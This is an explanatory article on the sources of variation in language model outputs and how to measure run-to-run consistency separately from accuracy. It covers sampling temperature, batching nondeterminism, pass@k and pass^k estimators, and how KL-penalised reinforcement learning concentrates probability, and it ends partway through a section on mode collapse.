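# How post-training and prompting affect the variance and reliability of language model outputs

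## Where the variation in a model's answers comes from

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. The same model may give different answers to the same question. Sometimes only the wording differs, and sometimes one answer is right and the other wrong. This matters to anyone who relies on a single answer, and to researchers, because a benchmark score averages over answers that could have been different. Developers can change a model's behaviour by training it further after its initial training (post-training), and both developers and users can change the text they give it (prompting). Both methods often raise the share of correct answers, but whether they also make answers more consistent depends on the kind of variation.

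### Sampling the next token

The pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the model's operator can set. A program called the decoder draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text.

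Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token's probability is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. At T = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, so the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the first token's probability rises to 0.867.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
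|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the chance that two independent draws disagree from about 49% to about 23%. It also raises accuracy from 66.5% to 86.7%, but only because the top-scoring token happens to be correct. If the scores of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, the same temperature change would reduce accuracy from 24.5% to 11.7%, and disagreement would still fall by the same amount.

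Top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The decoder sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, Canberra and Sydney remain, with new probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. At T = 0.5, Canberra alone reaches the threshold, so it is always drawn.

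Because each token becomes part of the input for the next step, drawing one different token can change the rest of the text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent, a program in which a model's output triggers actions. A few different tokens determine whether the agent looks up an order or escalates the complaint. They also stress that sampling is repeatable in principle. The "random" numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same text if all other conditions are identical. Fixing the seed repeats a single draw but leaves the model's distribution over possible outputs as wide as before.

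Users of some hosted models can no longer adjust these settings. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software layer for calling models from different companies, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p value other than the default. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists both settings as unsupported for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a similar error from a model that accepted only a temperature of 1. To get steadier answers, these users have to change the prompt, choose a different model, or combine several answers.

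### What training and prompting change

Development begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Its probabilities reflect the many ways people continue a piece of writing, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller collection of example prompts and answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates answers, and training makes those with a high predicted reward more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of pairs without a separate reward model, training the language model directly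 to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches a known solution or code passes its tests.

All of these methods change the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so they change the scores before temperature is applied. Post-training that changed the three scores above from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 would have the same effect as halving the temperature. It could also change how the tokens rank, which adjusting the temperature cannot do.

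A prompt leaves the weights alone. The best-known technique for reasoning tasks is to ask for step-by-step work before the answer, and the text that results is a chain of thought (CoT). A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought because its developers trained it to, typically with RLVR, and needs no such request. The two are easy to confuse, since the transcripts can look alike, but in the first case only the input has changed and in the second the model itself has. In both, the reasoning consists of ordinary sampled tokens. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, variation between two chains does not mean that the network searched at random among hidden lines of thought; the decoder may simply have drawn different tokens over a longer stretch. (Some applications do add a search or a vote around the model, as a separate step.) If x is the prompt, r a chain of thought and a the final answer, then

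P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

The chains can therefore vary a great deal while the answer hardly varies, provided that most of them lead to the same place.

### Variation that remains at temperature zero

The softmax formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software usually takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Identical prompts can still give different texts, even though no token is drawn at random. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero with Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights. They got 80 different texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York"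 and eight with "New York City".

The variation originates in rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. There is less agreement on why the order changes between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines rejects that explanation because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave the same result to the last bit. It attributes the change to batching. A server handles many users' requests together, and its low-level routines choose an order of summation to suit the number of requests, so an answer can depend on how busy the service was. When the lab substituted routines that add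 in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation, at least in that setup. In a separate test with a smaller model, the substitution increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Rounding differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts both alone and in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 next-token predictions. The top token changed in 62 of them, or 0.19%, and each time the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. If such changes occurred independently at that rate, about 85% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one. Tests can also miss the effect. In one model it disappeared for texts of 512 tokens, while at 384 tokens batches of 8 or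 16 changed the scores at more than half of the steps.

Long chains of thought give more chances for a near-tie between the two most probable tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties were common in reasoning models. They ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1.71 for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On the much larger MATH500, the standard deviations were 1.04 and 0.83. These results used a 16-bit number format, and with 32-bit arithmetic the variation on AIME'24 vanished for both models.

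Changing the software can produce larger shifts, and rounding is not always the cause. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU fixed and processed one request at a time at temperature zero. One reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranged from 61.87% to 78.47% across engines. Without one engine, Ollama, the range shrinks to about five points. The researchers traced the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to engines' default settings for adjusting token scores, which users can correct. Within one engine, most benchmark scores were identical across twelve seeds, as expected if changes in the batch are the main cause of variation between runs, since the batch never changed here.

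The text of a model's output can change without affecting whether its answer is correct. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on 1,000 GSM8K questions with and without prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when several prompts begin with the same text. Between 34% and 47% of the greedy outputs changed, but mean accuracy moved by less than one point for every model. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or larger share went from wrong to right. The system was therefore much more stable than a count of changed texts would suggest, but less stable than its average scores would suggest.

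Training can reduce even the variation caused by batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models with an added penalty when the gap between the two highest scores was too small. On GSM8K, the share of outputs that differed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

### Wording, training runs and the question to ask

Sampling and numerical effects can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. Changes in wording are a third source of variation. Two phrasings of a question are different inputs, so even a deterministic model may answer them differently, and lowering the temperature does not prevent this. The same is true when an agent retrieves a different document or finds a changed web page on its second run.

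The fourth source is the training run. Its random seed determines, among other things, the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the sampled answers that the model learns from, so two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds will not be identical. Someone who uses a single released model never sees this variation, but a researcher who trains one model and credits the training method with its steadier answers is assuming that the variation is small. Small numerical mismatches can also affect a run. In an RLVR experiment by Thinking Machines, mismatches between the program that sampled the answers and the program that updated the weights made the reward collapse partway through training when they were not corrected for. Training ran smoothly when the two programs agreed to the last bit.

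To test whether a method affects the variation from one of these sources, a researcher has to vary that source, hold the other three fixed, and compare the spread of outcomes with and without the method. Even then, the spread may narrow only because the answers are better on average. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), so raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 by itself cuts the variance from 0.21 to 0.09. For each of the four sources, the researcher therefore also has to check whether the method changes the variation by more than the shift in the average implies.

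## Measuring spread separately from average accuracy

Higher accuracy can increase the variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The variance peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the variance from 0.09 to 0.25 even though the model has improved. Measuring stability separately from accuracy requires a set of questions and more than one answer to at least some of them.

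The measures in this section treat every answer as either right or wrong. Other properties need separate measures: the branching factor for the number of plausible next tokens, diversity metrics for variety in wording or meaning, error-incoherence for the random share of a model's error, and calibration for how well a model's confidence matches its success rate.

### Two models with the same average

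Let the success rate p differ from question to question, write E[·] for an average over questions, and let p̄ = E[p] be the model's average accuracy. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left-hand side is the total variance of the outcome when someone picks a question at random and samples one answer. E[p(1 − p)] is the within-question variance, the average variance across repeated runs of the same question. Var(p) is the between-question variance, which is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible. This decomposition is the law of total variance, which Miller (2024) applied to language model benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

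The total depends only on average accuracy, so a researcher who samples one answer per question can estimate the total but not how it divides.

Suppose model A always solves the same 70% of the questions in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B solves each question with probability 0.7. A single run cannot distinguish them, but five attempts at each question can, because A's result on a given question never changes and B's often does.

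| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Within-question variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Between-question variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 0.70 | 0.168 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

Which model is better depends on the use. Someone with model A can find out which tasks it handles and give it only those. Model B may fail on any task, but its user can try again if correct answers are easy to recognise. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two such agents, both with 60% accuracy, and judge the one that always succeeds on the same tasks far easier to manage.

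Lowering the temperature can move a model from B's pattern towards A's. In one of Miller's examples, the questions are true-or-false and the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average accuracy is 50% and the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/6 is within questions and 1/12 between them. At temperature zero the model always gives the more probable answer, so p becomes 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half. Accuracy is still 50%, but all of the variance is now between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed such a shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The answers become steadier partly because the model now always gets wrong some questions that it used to get right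 sometimes.

### Success over several attempts

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. For independent attempts, averaged over questions,

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]  and  pass^k = E[pᵏ]

With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal average accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct outcome and sees only one attempt.

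To calculate pass^5, each question's accuracy has to be raised to the fifth power before averaging. Raising the average accuracy of 0.7 to the fifth power instead gives 0.168 for both models, which is right for B but far too low for A. For a given average accuracy, a model like B has the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k, while for a model like A the two are equal. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore measures run-to-run variation.

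Nobody observes p directly, only c successes in n recorded runs. Using c/n in its place gives a biased result: Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that it consistently underestimates pass@k. For pass^k the error goes the other way. The standard estimators instead ask what would happen if someone drew k of the n recorded runs without putting any back:

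pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a model succeeds on a question in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. The naive estimate would be (5/6)⁴, or 0.48. If the model succeeds in only one of six runs, pass@4 is 0.67 and the naive estimate is 0.52. The estimators based on C(n, k) are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over repeated experiments, but they need at least k runs per question.

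Measuring spread also requires runs that do not affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones. An agent that cancels a booking on its first attempt faces a different task on its second. Evaluators therefore reset the environment each time, but the task may still vary between runs. In τ-bench, for example, another language model plays the customer, so some of the spread comes from the customer's wording.

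Real models fall between A and B. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports results for a software assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, which attempted each of 89 command-line tasks five times. The assistant succeeded every time on 39 tasks, never on 19, and sometimes on the other 31. Its average accuracy was 62.2%, its pass@5 was 78.7%, and its pass^5 was 43.8%. With the same average accuracy, a model like A would have scored 62.2% on both pass@5 and pass^5, while a model like B would have scored 99.2% on pass@5 and 9.3% on pass^5.

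Two models with nearly the same average success rate can differ widely in how consistently they complete the same task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, in 57.4%. Astra completed 46.9% of the tasks in all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 17.6%, even though it completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once.

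A low pass^k can also result mostly from a small failure rate compounding over many attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of four closely related elementary prompts and sampled six answers to each prompt. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged only 85.8% on a score that requires 16 successes per family, four on each prompt. If each answer were independently right with probability 0.97, that score would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The failures are therefore concentrated in some families, as they are for model A. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail everyday simple questions, because it includes only prompts on which at least one model in a test panel had failed.

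### Outcome consistency and its bias

Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0. Multiplying out the square shows that this is the within-question variance on a different scale:

E[(2p − 1)²] = 1 − 4 E[p(1 − p)]

Since pass^2 is the average of p², the within-question variance also equals pass^1 − pass^2, so a published pass^k curve is enough to calculate both quantities. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, includes such curves from eight runs per task. The last three columns below are calculated from the first two and are approximate because the published values have only two decimals.

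| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^8 | Within-question variance | Its share of the total | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 42% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 45% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 61% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 30% | 0.76 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same average accuracy, but Sol repeats its results more often. Astra solves 76% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 64% for Sol. On the business tasks, Astra had looked like the consistent model because it was steadier than Kimi-K3, so consistency on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash has by far the lowest accuracy of the four models but the highest outcome consistency, because most of its repeated results are failures and the measure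 counts those the same as repeated successes.

Outcome consistency also rises with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one divides the variance by 0.25, the largest value possible for any task, rather than the largest possible at the model's own average accuracy. At average accuracy p̄, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2p̄ − 1)². If training raised model B's success rate from 0.7 to 0.9 on every question, this minimum and B's outcome consistency would both rise from 0.16 to 0.64. The within-question share of the total variance would stay at 100%, since B's failures would still be spread evenly over all the questions. That share is a better measure of whether a method has improved stability more than its effect on accuracy implies, although it becomes hard to estimate when accuracy is close to 0 or 1 because there is little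 variance left to divide.

The number of runs matters too. In practice researchers replace p with p̂, the observed success rate over K runs. Even if p̂ is right on average, its square is not, because chance deviations in either direction make (2p̂ − 1)² larger. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/K, so over many repetitions of the experiment

average of (2p̂ − 1)² = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The estimate is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. For a coin-flip task (p = 0.5) with five runs, the excess is 4 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.2. A three-to-two split has probability 20/32 and scores 0.04, a four-to-one split has probability 10/32 and scores 0.36, and a five-to-zero split has probability 2/32 and scores 1. The weighted average of these scores is 0.2, although the true value is 0.

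With five runs, model B would score 0.328 on average, about twice its true 0.16, while model A would still score 1. Rabanser and colleagues use this uncorrected formula with five runs. If every model gets K runs, the models keep their order on average, but the differences between their scores shrink to (K − 1)/K of their true size, a reduction of one fifth at K = 5. Unequal numbers of runs cause a bigger problem. Model B would score 0.58 on average with two runs and 0.20 with 20, so it would seem less consistent just because it was tested more.

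Adding tasks does not help, because every task has the same kind of bias. Wang shows how large the error can be for a related quantity, the between-question variance of the difference between two models. With five answers per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Multiplying p̂(1 − p̂) by K/(K − 1) before averaging corrects the estimate. Equivalently, outcome consistency can be computed as 1 minus twice the share of pairs of runs on the same task in which one run is right and the other is wrong. A single task can then get a negative score, but the average over tasks is unbiased.

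### Thresholds and votes

A threshold score is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a given fraction of its runs, such as 100%, 90% or 51%. The 90% score, for example, shows what share of tasks the model can do at least nine times out of ten. Model A scores 70% at all three thresholds. With a very large number of runs, model B scores 0% at the 100% and 90% thresholds and 100% at the 51% threshold. With only ten runs, B would average about 3%, 15% and 85%, because by chance it would reach the threshold on some questions and miss it on others. Threshold scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

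The 51% threshold is closely related to majority voting, which means sampling several answers and returning the most frequent one. This changes the system and does not only measure it. With two possible answers and five samples, the vote is right if at least three samples are:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly with probability p. A majority vote over five independent samples is then correct with probability 0.84 when p = 0.7 and 0.16 when p = 0.3. The variance of the final answer falls from 0.21 to 0.14 in both cases, but accuracy improves only when p = 0.7, because voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. With more than two possible answers, the correct one only needs to be the most common, so voting can still improve accuracy at p = 0.4 if the wrong answers are scattered. Voting also requires a way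 to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

With enough votes, model B would answer every question correctly, while model A would remain at 70%. Wang warns that if one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90% of the time, voting on the first model's answers might have produced the same gain. Wang also considers repeated attempts with a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs. A model with p = 0.1 on every question eventually solves them all, while one with p = 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest never solves more than half, even though its average accuracy is five times as high.

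### More questions or more samples

A benchmark average is itself an estimate, and its standard error describes how far it would typically move if the researcher drew new questions of the same kind and sampled new answers. For n independent questions with K answers each, Miller's formula is

SE = √[ (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / n ]

Adding questions reduces both parts of the variance, while adding answers per question reduces only the within-question part. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one answer per question to two removes a third of the variance of the average, four answers remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes as many answers as going from one to two per question, but it removes half of the variance. If new questions are available at no extra cost, a given number of answers therefore estimates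 average accuracy most precisely with one answer per question. Repeated answers are as precise as new questions only for a model like B.

The engineering blog of Indeed, a job-search company, expresses the same trade-off through the intraclass correlation ρ, the between-question share of the total variance. With K answers to each of n questions, the sample carries as much information as nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, then 1,000 answers, five for each of 200 questions, carry as much information as 333 independent ones. Indeed's estimates of ρ on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ranged from about 0 to 0.9. The blog recommends using three or five runs where the budget allows, and computing the interval by resampling whole questions with all their runs.

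Another simulation took a majority vote for each question and treated the accuracy of those votes as the accuracy of a single answer. With 200 questions and three runs, only 6.7% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true single-answer accuracy, and with five runs none did, because the majority vote was more accurate than a single answer.

A small standard error on a model's average score does not show that the model is consistent from run to run. In Li and colleagues' results, Astra varies less between runs than Kimi-K3, yet its average has the larger standard error, at 2.03 points against 1.55. Averaging over 20 runs per task removes nearly all of the run-to-run variance, so the standard error mostly reflects differences between tasks, which are larger for Astra. Applying Miller's formula in reverse puts the within-task share of total variance at about 15% for Astra and just over half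 for Kimi-K3.

Evaluators often run the whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the scores, which captures only the within-question part of the variance. Model A would get an error bar of zero this way, but its standard error on a 100-question benchmark is 4.6 points, because a different 100 questions could have included more that it cannot solve. The standard deviation across runs is also an imprecise estimate of run-to-run variation. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from the individual answers.

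A model also tends to get related questions right or wrong together, such as those about the same passage of text or from the same software project. A given number of questions therefore yields a less precise estimate of accuracy when they come from fewer sources. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested whether evaluators can predict this loss of precision from the correlation between same-source problems in earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from public software projects, the predicted effect on precision was within a few percent of the measured one for a typical system, provided that the tasks came from at least two projects.

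Evidence on how to spend a fixed budget mostly favours asking more questions and varying their wording over repeating the same prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divided a budget between questions, prompt wordings and repeats in a case where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. An allocation based on a small pilot study used all the available questions before adding new wordings. Asking everything three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this allocation. Asking as many questions as possible also worked well, but the error stopped falling once the questions ran out.

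Sampling several answers per question helps much more when a researcher compares two versions of a model, as in any test of post-training or prompting. Both versions answer the same questions, and the analysis uses the difference on each one. Questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so taking the difference removes much of the between-question variance but leaves the run-to-run variance of both versions. Wang compared many pairs of models across several benchmarks and found that run-to-run variance was usually the larger part of the remaining variance. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. For a hypothetical paired test with 198 questions, Miller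 calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Measuring stability requires running the same task more than once. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives exactly the right average, but an evaluator who has seen only one run per task can't know that they agree. The researchers proved that any interval that is valid in every case must then stay wide. They therefore run every task once and a random quarter of the tasks a second time, and use the number of disagreements to narrow the interval. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals on average than randomly sampling the same number of outputs (1,100) for 15 of 16 model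 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Two runs per question are enough for an unbiased estimate of within-question variance over a whole benchmark, but they provide little information about any one question. Even if a model succeeds in all five of five runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is only about 0.55, and with 20 successes in 20 runs it is about 0.86. Estimating pass@k for large k also requires many runs per question. But Yang (2026) found in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that adding questions helps far more than adding runs per question in determining whether one model's pass@k curve drops below another's. Points at nearby values of k are calculated from the same recorded answers and rise or fall together, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross.

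## How post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs

In reinforcement learning, researchers need only the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model to calculate the highest-scoring distribution over answers, and therefore how varied a perfectly trained model's answers would be. They have to measure how much real models' answers narrow, and at which stage of training.

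### The best distribution under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives the complete answer y. Let π₀(y) be the probability of that answer under the starting model, which researchers call the reference policy, and let R(y) be its reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

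KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The goal of training is the distribution π with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Taking −β outside the sum turns the objective into

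J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ln π(y) − ln π₀(y) − R(y)/β]

Now define a new distribution G, in which Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one:

G(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

By this definition, ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β equals ln G(y) + ln Z. Substituting that into the objective gives

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ G) + β ln Z

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best possible model is G itself. G is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. The DPO training rule comes from the same formula.

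Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, so for any two answers a and b

G(a) / G(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If both have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds of A to B stay at 1.5 to 1 for any β. A reward gap of 0.1 in A's favor multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, at β = 0.05, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.01.

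| Rewards | β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any | 0.6 | 0.4 | 48% |
| A higher by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 15% |
| A higher by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 0.006% |
| B higher by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.169 | 0.831 | 28% |
| B higher by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 | 0.014% |

The reward widens A's lead only if A scores higher, whereas a lower temperature always widens it. The reward can also put B ahead when β is below 0.1 / ln 1.5, or about 0.25, as in the last two rows.

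In RLHF, the reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so ties are rare. A gap of 0.1 may reflect a real difference in quality or a quirk of the reward model, and the formula amplifies both equally. When human raters favour familiar-sounding text, the extra reward goes to answers that were already likely. Ties are normal in RLVR because a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

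Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also given. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1 and values of β from 0.05 to 1. In the configurations that trained stably, a lower β gave higher accuracy, so a developer who wants high benchmark scores has a reason to keep the penalty weak. They also found that much training software does not optimise the objective above. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, usually includes the penalty in a way that gives a biased gradient. G is therefore an idealisation of what those runs move towards.

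### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that correct optimisation should reduce variety. "Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates on one of several good answers and neglects the others. This happens when rewards are unequal and the KL penalty is weak, because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, the penalty's weight. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if they were equally likely before training.

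GX-Chen and colleagues make a different argument about answers with equal rewards. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method with probability 0.30 and by an unusual one with probability 0.02, and is wrong the remaining 68% of the time. With a small β, the best distribution has almost no wrong answers, and the two methods have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. The ratio between them is still 15 to 1, because the objective preserves the starting model's ratio for any choice of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they require all high-reward answers to have high probability. But the starting model didn't meet that requirement either, and the unusual method is now three times as common as before.

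*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents collapse to a deterministic or nearly deterministic distribution. Its argument is that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, then so does G, because exp(R/β) is never zero. This is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. In the example with β = 0.01, B keeps a probability of 0.003%, or about one in 33,000 answers, and top-p truncation at 0.9 would remove it entirely. A KL penalty preserves variety only if β is large enough. At β = 1, the same reward gap multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

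GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result their formula doesn't fully explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With equal rewards, however, the best distribution keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run should therefore end on 1 alone only if the base model hardly ever produced a 2, and no run should end on 2 alone. Something during training must have added to the imbalance.

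Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They analyse a model that chooses among a few outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, and follow the exact gradient of the average reward without a penalty. Let aᵢ be the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

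Each answer's update is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a common answer gets a larger update than an equally good rare one. Suppose correct answers A and B have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, and a wrong answer has 0.25. The average reward is 0.75, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.25. Their updates are 0.1125 and 0.075, so A's lead over B grows even though both earn the same reward.

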